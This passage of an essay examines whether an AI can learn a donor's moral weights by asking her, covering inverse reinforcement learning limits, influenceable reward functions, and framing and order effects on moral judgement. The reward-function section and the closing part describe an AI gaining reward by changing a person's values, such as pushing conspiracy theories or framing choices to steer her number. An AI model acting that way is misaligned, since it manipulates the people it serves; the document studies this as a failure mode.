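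A defender of asking can reply that people can answer these further questions too. This reply is stronger than Seth Baum allows. Trustees who will never agree about hens may readily agree to vote, and to stop arguing by the end of the month. Higher-level questions like these are often so dull that nobody disputes the answers. The reply works less well when everyone can see which procedure favors which result, as the three trustees can. And if the donor has no opinion about whether to visit the farm before or after she gives a number, someone else has to choose for her.

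The other reply is that every process has to stop somewhere, and ordinary institutions do. Juries reach verdicts without first agreeing on a theory of evidence, and elections have closing dates. Baum's own example can support this reply. Men voted under an unjust rule and used it to adopt a better one, so a process doesn't need a perfect starting point if it can correct itself. Still, women had to wait for men to agree, and hens and future people can't even campaign as women did. Institutions can also reasonably stop early because they can usually start again, with an appeal or another election. A rule would share this advantage only if the trustees could revise it.

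An AI that worked out ethics for itself would face the regress too. It would have to decide how to reason, and if anti-realism extends to philosophical method, there would be no fact about which way is correct. Baum accepts a version of this point when he says that designers who build in their own ethical theory still have to decide whose interests count. The regress therefore can't show that reasoning about ethics is better than asking people, though it does show that asking can't replace all of the reasoning, because someone has to choose what to ask.

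The reply about stopping defeats any demand that people justify the whole process before they build the AI, although designers still have to make some choices at the start. It doesn't defeat the claim that someone in the process must be competent. Stopping before the donor visits the farm may give a different number from stopping afterwards. Choosing between them may take philosophical skill or only common sense, depending partly on how much people's answers change with the order, the wording and the information they receive. If the answers hardly change, almost any sensible way of asking will do.

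## What formal results say about reading values off choices

However sensibly the AI asks, it gets only a record of what the donor said and chose, and it still has to work out from that what she values. Machine learning researchers study this step as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers give a program a reward function that scores its behavior, and the program learns to score well. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's behavior and tries to find the reward function behind it.

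### Planners and reward functions

If the donor always chose what she valued most, her choices between grants would reveal how she ranks them. But she may choose out of ignorance, haste or habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore describe a person by two things. Her reward function *R* represents what she values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner *p*, which includes her skill at reasoning and all her biases, turns those values into actions. Together they produce her policy *π*, the full list of what she would do in every situation, written *p*(*R*) = *π*. The AI sees only the policy and must infer the reward function from it. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces her policy is a candidate.

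Asking the donor outright doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer, "a tenth", is also an action that her planner helped to produce.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suppose that the AI already knows her whole policy. It could predict every grant she would make and every answer she would give, so if it still can't determine something, the reason is not a lack of data.

### Three donors who choose alike

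Suppose a donor always picks a grant to a children's ward (A) over a grant to a sanctuary for hens (B). At least three descriptions of her fit these choices perfectly.

| Donor | Value of A | Value of B | Planner | Predicted choice | Grant that serves her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Picks the option she values more | A | A |
| Minimiser | 0 | 1 | Picks the option she values less | A | B |
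| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever it is worth to her | A | Either |

No choice the donor makes can rule out the possibility that she is a minimiser, absurd as that seems. Suppose the AI funds the sanctuary and the donor protests that this is the reverse of what she wants. A minimiser would protest too, because she always does what serves her values worst. Observing more choices doesn't help, because each description can be extended to fit any behavior. The donor counts as a maximiser if her values assign 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and as a minimiser if those numbers are swapped. Describing her as a creature of habit requires only a list of what she does.

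Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner simply returns the policy whatever the reward function is. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The AI can't safely hedge, either. Regret is the value lost by not taking the best available course. If the AI funds A and the donor is a minimiser, its regret is 1, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is one half whether she is a maximiser or a minimiser, and no other plan has a better worst case. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

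### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest theory, a rule known as Occam's razor. To apply it here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

An example with invented numbers shows why the razor fails. Suppose the shortest program for the donor's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any pair that fits her yields the policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, and the instruction to do that might take 100 bits. So no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, or there would be a shorter program for the policy. Another short instruction can build the maximiser, the minimiser or the creature of habit from the policy, for a total of perhaps 1,000,100 bits. All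 three are therefore within about 200 bits of the simplest description possible.

Suppose a sensible description of the donor is also available: she cares about children and hens, tires easily and is bad with large numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this description is longer than the other three because it has to specify how far each bias distorts each choice, which can't be read off her behavior. For example, people from different cultures explain the same conduct differently, and one person may change her mind about which of her own choices were rational. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their case as a conjecture.

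Showing that simplicity is not enough to identify an agent's values from its choices doesn't require the conjecture. If we reverse every value in the sensible description and have the planner reverse them back before acting, the new description predicts the same behavior and adds only two minus signs. So even if the sensible description were the simplest, a description with exactly opposite values would be almost as simple.

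The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right description of the donor is a single character. But the designer would have to know the right description first. Occam's razor still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length, given some adjustment to how planners take in reward functions.

### The assumption that separates them

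We can tell the three donors apart if we assume that each tends to choose what she values more. Many researchers make this assumption by using the Boltzmann model, in which people choose with some randomness. The odds that a donor picks A over B are e^(*β* × gap), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B, and *β* measures how reliably her choices follow her values.

Suppose the donor picks A 88% of the time. That fits a *β* of 2 and a gap of 1, since e² is about 7.4 and odds of 7.4 to 1 come to 88%. It fits a *β* of −2 and a gap of −1 equally well, which describes a noisy minimiser. Researchers rule out the minimiser by requiring *β* to be zero or more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does this when it defines the model. The requirement is easy to miss because it seems so natural, but no observation of the donor supports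 it.

Choosing among these descriptions of the donor requires a claim about which of her choices are mistakes. If she is a maximiser, none of her choices of A is a mistake; if she is a minimiser, all of them are; and if she acts only from habit and values nothing, none of them could be. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

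An anti-realist can accept all this, since the assumption requires no moral fact about hens. But the AI needs at least one premise that no answer could supply, so it can't rely on asking alone.

Asking the donor what she values relies on the premise that she isn't a minimiser. Nobody believes she is, but ruling that out doesn't settle the cases that matter. Suppose she says "a thousandth" in her office and "a tenth" just after visiting a battery farm. She may have been ignorant in the office, or the visit may have upset her and clouded her judgment. On either explanation she is trying to say what she values, so an AI that prefers one is relying on a further assumption that reasonable people dispute.

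Knowing how someone decides, as well as what she chooses, might help show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table, holding a hand that only a very unlikely one could beat. Her opponent Bob bets as if he has that hand, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems confident. An observer who could see which calculation she made could tell which she wanted, but only if they already knew what each part of the calculation represented, and the parts of a human brain aren't labeled.

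### What stronger assumptions can do

In practice, researchers add assumptions and ask what they can then recover, as economists have long done. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how far choices reveal preferences and beliefs. The unknowns are a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions will lead to, and how heavily she discounts the future. With two situations and two options in each, there are eleven unknown numbers, and her choices supply only two. Economists often close the gap by assuming that rewards and beliefs follow a formula with few unknowns. If they also assumed that her beliefs were accurate, they would misread the values of a donor who wrongly pictures a sunny barnyard.

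She may also not have looked closely at her options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a test for whether someone's choices fit a model in which attention takes effort. When they do, the test yields a set of possible values, each paired with an account of how much effort attention takes, that explain the choices equally well. The donor might care little about hens, or she might care a good deal but not have read the second page of the application.

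An AI can misread a person's values from her choices even if she makes no mistakes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. They show that a standard method of learning rewards from choices can confuse these two motives. With unlimited data on choices between single steps, the method scores each state by everything she expects to follow from it, rather than by what she values in the state itself.

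Confusing means with ends can be harmful. Suppose the donor hates lobbying dinners but attends them because they occasionally lead to a farming reform. Her AI learns that she chooses dinners and books one for every night, without ever going on to the reform. Marklund and colleagues prove that something like this happens in a three-state model where the goal is very valuable but hard to return to, and the unpleasant step before it is easy to repeat. In that model, even a slight confusion of means with ends produces the worst possible result. Their proof covers only this model, though they expect the problem to be more common. A person could often prevent the mistake by asking the donor whether she would still go to the dinners if they achieved nothing.

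Another approach is to learn from examples how people fall short of their goals. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system to predict rewards from behavior, using examples where the researchers already know the rewards. They prove that with enough data its guesses are as good as the behavior allows, and it did well on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were poor. The method also has the advantage of needing no theory of human error. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a mistaken model of behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward function, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the result.

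But the method needs people whose values researchers already know, and who make the same kinds of mistakes as the person the AI will serve. Researchers can know volunteers' goals by assigning them in a game, but they have no group of donors for whom they already know the correct weight to give a hen. The AI would have to assume that the donor's mistakes about hens are like the volunteers' mistakes in the game.

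Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still learning what they like. If a person's average regret shrinks toward zero, an observer can eventually learn which option is best for her, but that assumption alone gives no general way to recover her full reward function. Knowing the best option would be enough to recommend films, but the donor's number depends on *how much* she values each option. An observer who knew only that she prefers the sanctuary couldn't tell whether a hen counts for a tenth or a half. If we assume instead that her choices follow the Boltzmann model and that her estimates of her own rewards improve fast enough, the observer can recover the rewards once it fixes the scale.

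The choices of several people may reveal more about their values than the choices of one person. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows how to separate values from biases in the judgments of many raters under certain conditions, one of which is that no bias is common to all of them. If all three trustees undervalued hens because hens have blank faces, the method would treat that bias as one of their values.

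### How people manage it

People infer one another's values every day, although the theorem applies to them too. If a friend orders a salad while staring at someone else's chips, we guess that she would rather have the chips. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection to their own result. People often agree about what others prefer and when they are making mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that humans share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observing behavior. An AI with the same assumptions could infer people's values as well as people do.

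A language model might learn these assumptions from its training text. Novels, gossip and advice columns often explain why someone did something she didn't want to do, and a model trained on them may come to explain behavior the same way. If so, nobody has to write the assumptions down, and the theorem poses little problem for an AI that talks to the donor and thinks about her in ordinary language.

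The theorem itself doesn't count against this hope, because it concerns what anyone can infer from behavior without assumptions about how people err. It gives no estimate of how often a particular method will misread a particular person. A method can work well in practice if its assumptions are roughly true of the people it serves, which is an empirical question.

A model that can discuss human motives sensibly may still learn something strange when developers train it on people's choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that the standard method treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for choosing one of them, and that nothing in training limits the model to inferences a human would find reasonable. If the donor happened to prefer the shorter of two grant applications several times, the model might learn that she values brevity. It would probably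 be safer for an AI to put its interpretation into words and let her correct it.

The other reason is that people share assumptions about some cases but not others. Almost everyone agrees that a man who drinks petrol, thinking it is gin, has made a mistake, but people disagree about whether a donor who weeps at a battery farm is seeing clearly or being sentimental. Human writing contains both opinions, so an AI that inherited human assumptions would inherit the disagreement. It would need either to resolve the disagreement or to recognize it and tell the donor.

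### Values that change, and that an AI can change

Even if the AI could read the donor's values perfectly at every moment, it would still have to decide which moment's values count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give a person a different reward function for each "cognitive state" she might be in, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. At each step, the AI's action can change both the world and her cognitive state. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

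In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the AI shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, an AI that leaves him alone earns 30. An AI that shows him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, if each step is scored by the values Bob holds at the time.

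Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI in such cases, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose values the AI serves | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI may change her however it likes |
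| Initial reward | Hers at the start | The AI may hold her to views she would have outgrown, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have come to hold without the AI | The AI gives up on helping her to improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
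| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking only one step ahead | The AI can do less for her, and may still influence her for a quick gain |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the AI may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to hold, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | If those values conflict sharply, the AI may have to do nothing |

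An AI that optimizes initial reward ignores changes in a person's values, but it can still have reason to cause them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, and his AI can motivate him to become one. He will hate being a poet, but an AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him anyway and keep him at it. A short planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that looks one step ahead will give people clickbait, which pleases them for a moment and then disillusions them.

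Privileged reward covers theories of choice on reflection, including coherent extrapolated volition, so it brings back the question of which way of reflecting to use. The difficulty is in choosing the objective, because Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen one, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function.

An AI can't infer the right objective just from people's scores and how its actions change them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is up she will be glad of it and will want more. Diana has the same scores as Bob, and the AI's actions change them both in the same way. Yet most people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, and no formula that uses only the scores and the changes can recommend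 both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in that description. If the donor visited a battery farm, the visit might resemble Diana's nudge or Bob's first conspiracy theory, and the donor's approval afterwards wouldn't show which.

These toy cases prove only that each objective can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose values are changing even without a theory of how to do it. An AI might likewise settle for acceptable rather than optimal conduct.

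*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more modest safeguard that limits how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and in total. The donor's AI might be allowed to move the weight she gives to hens by no more than 0.01 in a conversation and 0.05 in a year. That would make it much harder for the poultry industry to use the AI to talk her out of caring about hens. But if she had never heard that hens feel pain, she might want a large and sudden change, and the limits would slow that too. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline for judging a change depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so someone has to choose the baseline as well as the limits.

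## Experiments on how people answer moral questions

How carefully the AI has to ask the donor depends on how much its way of asking would change her answer. Psychologists have studied this mainly by giving different groups the same moral problem in different wordings, or the same set of problems in different orders. If the groups answer differently, something besides the problem itself has affected their answers.

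### The same outcome in two wordings

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that a safe program would save 200 people, while a risky one had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group read about the same two programs described in terms of deaths, so under the safe one 400 people would die. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the safe program, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

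*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 published experiments with 49,564 participants to estimate how large such framing effects usually are. In experiments that gave different wordings to different groups, the groups differed on average by 0.50 standard deviations, conventionally considered a medium effect. But small studies that found small effects seemed to be missing, as would happen if journals preferred striking results. Adjusting for an estimated 93 missing results reduced the average to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). Students were about as susceptible as other people, and the effect was not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake.

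Suppose half of the people who read one wording approve of an act, and attitudes follow a bell curve. If the other wording shifts attitudes toward approval by 0.50 standard deviations, about 69% of its readers would approve, compared with about 59% for a shift of 0.22.

These averages come mostly from the disease problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from that problem or a modified version of it. The donor isn't choosing between a safe option and a gamble, as people in the disease problem are, so the averages are only a rough guide to how much wording would change the weight she gives a hen.

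### How many people change their answers

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that most moral judgements stay the same when the question is framed differently. She is answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without a supporting argument. She replies that he has to show that framing often determines people's answers, not just that it has some effect.

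One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man called Nick lies to a buyer about a defective car. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. The gap is 22 points, so she infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. She does the same calculation for other experiments, most of them about order, and gets an average of 80% for those that found a significant effect.

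She thinks 80% is probably enough for a belief to be justified until there is further reason to doubt it. She also expects everyday moral judgements to be more stable than those in the experiments, most of which use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views. Research outside ethics finds that framing influences people less when they hold strong attitudes.

McDonald and colleagues object to this calculation because a gap between two groups shows only the net change, and the order may have shifted people's answers in both directions. In the car experiment, at least 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The share could equally be 46%, if 34% would call the lie to a friend worse only after reading about the stranger first, and another 12% only after reading about the friend first. So the experiment shows that *at most* 78% would have given the same answer.

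To find out how many people switch answers, researchers have to show both frames to the same people. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) reports doing this with four types of framing effect and concludes that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This design has its own weakness, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

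Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote both replies to Demaree-Cotton, but the two sides' numbers are fairly similar. A shift of 0.50 standard deviations is about 19 points, which is close to her 20. The correction for missing studies supports her side, because if published experiments exaggerate framing effects, her average of 80% may be too low. The two sides mainly disagree about how unstable a belief can be and still be justified, and McDonald and colleagues say that science alone can't settle that.

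The donor should probably tolerate less than most people, since her rule is permanent. Several frames may also affect her at once. If three frames each had an independent one-in-five chance of changing her answer, she would keep it through all three only about half the time. Demaree-Cotton replies to this objection that nobody had yet studied how frames combine. Their effects might overlap, with each frame swaying the same people.

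*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) also points out that framing may change how strong a moral intuition is, even if it rarely changes which intuition people have. That matters little for a yes-or-no question, but it could matter for the donor, who could say in every condition that hens count for something and still give a tenth in one and a fiftieth in another.

### Professional philosophers

Some philosophers objected that the participants in the early experiments were amateurs. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, explains this objection, known as the expertise defense. According to this defense, critics can't generalize from untrained people to trained philosophers and have to test the philosophers instead.

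In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which philosophers read moral cases affects their judgments. Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People tend to condemn the push in either order, but those who read Switch first tend to approve of diverting the boxcar, while those who read Push first tend to judge the diversion almost as harshly as the push. The order affected philosophers about as much as the two comparison groups.

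The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) describes a question at the end of the survey about whether it is worse to use one person's death as a means of saving several than to cause it as a side effect. The view that it is worse, called the doctrine of the double effect, is a standard way to justify treating Push and Switch differently. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, endorsement ranged from 70% to 28% overall and from 62% to 29% among ethicists with doctorates.

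Schwitzgebel's simplest explanation is that the order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about them, and that the philosophers then chose principles to fit those judgements. If he is right, asking the donor for her principles instead of her verdicts would not avoid the problem, because her principles might depend on which cases she had just considered.

In 2015 the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, looked for conditions that would protect philosophers from biased judgment. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 who had them in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds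 on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others.

None of this reduced the effects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. In problems about a disease and a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were affected about as much as the rest.

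The new study gave less support to the earlier result about principles. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, against 62% of those who read it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the surveys differed in several ways, and that too few philosophers took part under the original conditions for a fair comparison. They did find that the choice of cases affected answers about a different principle. Philosophers who had read about a lever and a trapdoor instead of a push were more likely to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases like these, but the evidence that it affects their principles is mixed.

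A minute and a half is also very little time for a philosopher, and the participants had nothing at stake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising. They are still inclined to think that enough expertise would help, and would not expect the order of the cases to change the judgments of Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote influential papers on the trolley problem.

Of the people told to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases as morally equal, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected both groups' answers about equally. So if the donor thinks for longer and gives a new number, that number may still depend just as much on how the AI asked.

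### Which differences are only framing

An experiment can reveal a framing effect only if its two versions are the same in every way that ought to affect the answer, and people disagree about whether they are. David Mandel suggests that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, the two safe programs are not the same, and it may be reasonable to prefer one and reject the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second, but it had less effect when the problem came second. They would also expect experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact. They allow that the answers might still be rational for some other reason.

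Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a man is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, calling him either "Jim" or "you". According to Demaree-Cotton's table of results, 53% of non-philosophers said he was obliged to shoot when he was "Jim", but only 19% did when he was "you". The pattern was reversed among philosophers, with 9% for "Jim" and 36% for "you".

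Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a bias. People know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim, such as their motives, their abilities and how the killing would affect them. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why philosophers' answers shifted in the opposite direction from other people's.

The donor's visit to a battery farm raised the same difficulty, and an experiment that measured precisely how the visit changed her number would not remove it. But people can often tell bias from information without philosophy. For example, hardly anyone thinks the order of two grants on a form should matter, and ordinary survey designers know to shuffle them.

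### Defending an answer one did not give

People may also fail to recognize which answers are theirs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments ought to permit mass surveillance of email to fight crime and terrorism.

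The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements participants had rated. These statements were on a lightly glued slip, and when a participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should forbid surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

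Participants noticed slightly fewer than half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who felt more strongly about a statement were more likely to notice the change, but almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9. People who said that they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

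Politeness might explain some of this, since it is awkward to tell a stranger that his form is wrong. Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy by telling people to take their time and promising not to judge their opinions. Participants could also plausibly say they had ticked the wrong box, and most of those who noticed a change did assume that they had misread or mismarked the form. Participants may also have had some reason to trust the form over their memory, because people's written answers are usually their own. But that explains only why they accepted the answer, not how they could argue for it so readily.

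The effect also occurs outside morality. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the first experiment of this kind asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then handed them the other photograph. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report that other researchers have replicated the effect in various domains, and that people sometimes come to like the substituted option more within seconds.

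Suppose the AI mistakenly records the donor's "a tenth" as "a hundredth" and reads it back to her. She may well confirm it and argue sensibly for it. So her confirmation, even with reasons, is weaker evidence than it seems that the number is hers.

Hall and colleagues suggest that participants were more open to the other side than their ratings implied. They think this flexibility may not be a defect on a question as hard as the conflict between Israel and Hamas. They don't conclude that people lack moral attitudes, because that would mean that about half of the Swedish public has no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

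### Answers built when someone asks

A theory associated with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic goes further, holding that people often have no existing preference and construct one in response to the question. The theory would explain preference reversals, in which a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher value on the one she turned down. For example, if the AI asked the donor to choose between a children's clinic and a sanctuary for hens, she might fund the clinic. If it asked her how much money each deserved, she might name $40,000 for the clinic and $60,000 for the sanctuary. Choosing might make her think about who would benefit, while naming a sum might make her think about how many would.

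If the theory is right about her, neither method distorts her real preference, because she had none until the AI asked. Framing effects fit this theory, but they also fit the more ordinary idea that she already had a view and some questions bring it out badly. Hall and colleagues observe that knowing whether someone already held an attitude or formed it when asked reveals little about how stable it is. She may easily give up an old conviction, or hold one she formed this afternoon for the rest of her life.

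If the donor forms a weight only when she is asked, whoever words the question helps to shape her answer. Constructing an answer this way isn't a mistake, since any weight she adopts has to come from somewhere. The AI also has no earlier weight to discover, so an anti-realist may think that asking her is enough. She may not care that the wording influenced her, but if she does, she could disown a number that she sincerely gave.

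### Whether people would keep their answers

A realist can treat all these experiments as evidence that people have poor access to the moral truth. Whether the bystander in Switch acts wrongly doesn't depend on which case people read first, so anyone whose verdict changes with the order would be mistaken in one of the two orders. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth can't say this. On that view, an order effect can show at most that a person gave an answer she wouldn't stand by if she knew what had produced it, and it doesn't always show that.

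This suggests a test in which researchers tell people how the wording or the order affects answers like theirs, show them the other version, and see whether they keep their original answer.

Suppose the donor says "a tenth" after watching a film about battery farms, and the AI tells her that people who watch the film first tend to give higher weights. She might reply that of course it moved her, since she watched it to find out what the farms were like. Her answer would then pass the test. She might instead say that she doesn't want the accident of what she saw first to decide where the money goes. She would then be rejecting "a tenth" without having another number to replace it, because every way of asking her involves some order. She would have to choose a procedure, as she would with the two arguments that she could hear in either order.

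Aaron Maltais proposed a similar test in a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog post, asking whether philosophers would revise their views after learning about the order effect. Schwitzgebel said he didn't know. He thought the information might weaken the effect, or might strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might not match the moral truth, or whatever else such reflection is meant to find. This is less of a problem for an anti-realist, since a stable and well-informed answer may be all there is to find, though a donor might also keep her answer out of pride.

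Hall and colleagues showed every participant how the trick worked and asked whether anything had seemed wrong, but they don't report asking people to rate the statements again. Their experiment therefore doesn't show which view people would have kept once they knew about it.

In the 2015 study of philosophers, the 62% who already knew about framing effects were no less prone to them. But knowing that wording affects people in general is different from learning that it has just affected you, and participants weren't told what had influenced their own answers.

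Participants also answered one problem worded in terms of lives saved and another worded in terms of deaths, in random order. Their choices split more evenly on a wording when it came second than when it came first. They may have been trying to stay consistent with their first answer, which the other wording had influenced. If so, showing the donor both versions isn't enough, because the one she sees first may still affect her. A good test would vary the order between people and leave enough time between versions for them to forget their first answer.

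Public deliberation might do better, since it gives people balanced information, time to think and opponents to answer. If they change their minds and approve of the change afterwards, their approval carries some weight, because they know more than before. But approval alone is not enough. Many of the people in the park approved of views because they didn't know the views came from a strip of glued paper. Participants in a deliberation would have to know what had changed their minds, including who spoke first and who chose the briefing papers.

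Someone who favors elicitation can reasonably point out that this test is itself elicitation, since it consists of giving people more information and asking them again. Much of it requires only a competent psychologist. But someone still has to decide which of the many influences on the donor's answer to tell her about.

### Why training gives no simple protection

Philosophers do learn something from their training. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Yet someone who is excellent at evaluating arguments can still react differently to Switch after reading Push, and she will be well equipped to defend whichever reaction she had. Schwitzgebel suggested in 2012 that philosophical skill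 is largely skill in finding principles to justify such reactions. The mixed results of 2015 make that less certain, but the order of the cases still affected the judgments of experts and non-experts alike.

Philosophers also get little corrective feedback, unlike chess players, who tend to lose when they misjudge a position. A philosopher usually sees a pair of cases in one order and never learns what she would have thought had she seen them in the other, so more years of the same practice may not help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training people with feedback or changing how they encounter the choice may be more useful. The problem extends beyond ethics. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that personality still influenced the judgements of people with verified expertise in the free will debate.

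These experiments test reactions to short, difficult cases, and such reactions are only part of philosophical competence as defined here. The results are evidence against trusting anyone's verdict on a hard case just because she is well trained and can defend it well. They don't show that philosophers are bad at spotting a false premise or a conflict between two commitments, and the donor needs help with both.

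An AI that learned to do philosophy from human writing might likewise learn to defend its verdicts fluently without making them any more stable. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, but this would not necessarily fix the problem, because a grader who sees only one argument cannot tell what the AI would have argued if the cases had come in a different order.

An AI's instability should be easier to detect than a person's, though. Developers can give the same cases to fresh copies of the AI in every order and compare the answers, whereas the donor can't forget Push before she reads Switch. If the answers differ, the developers know not to rely on any one of them. But even if the AI passes this check because every copy answers that a hen counts for a thousandth, the donor might still reject that number.

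## AI influence on moral choices and what counts as manipulation

An AI that gives the same answer every time could still talk the donor into accepting it. A realist can object if the AI leads her away from the correct weight, but someone who thinks no weight is correct needs a different objection. They can object if the AI lies about hens, since there are facts about hens, but an AI can change what a person cares about without telling her anything false.

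### Three accounts and one case

Suppose the donor asks the AI to explain the choice to her before she names a number. It could begin with a day in the life of a caged hen, or with the operations a children's ward would have to cancel. Both descriptions are accurate and relevant to her decision. The AI knows she will settle on a tenth if it begins with the hen and on a hundredth if it begins with the ward.

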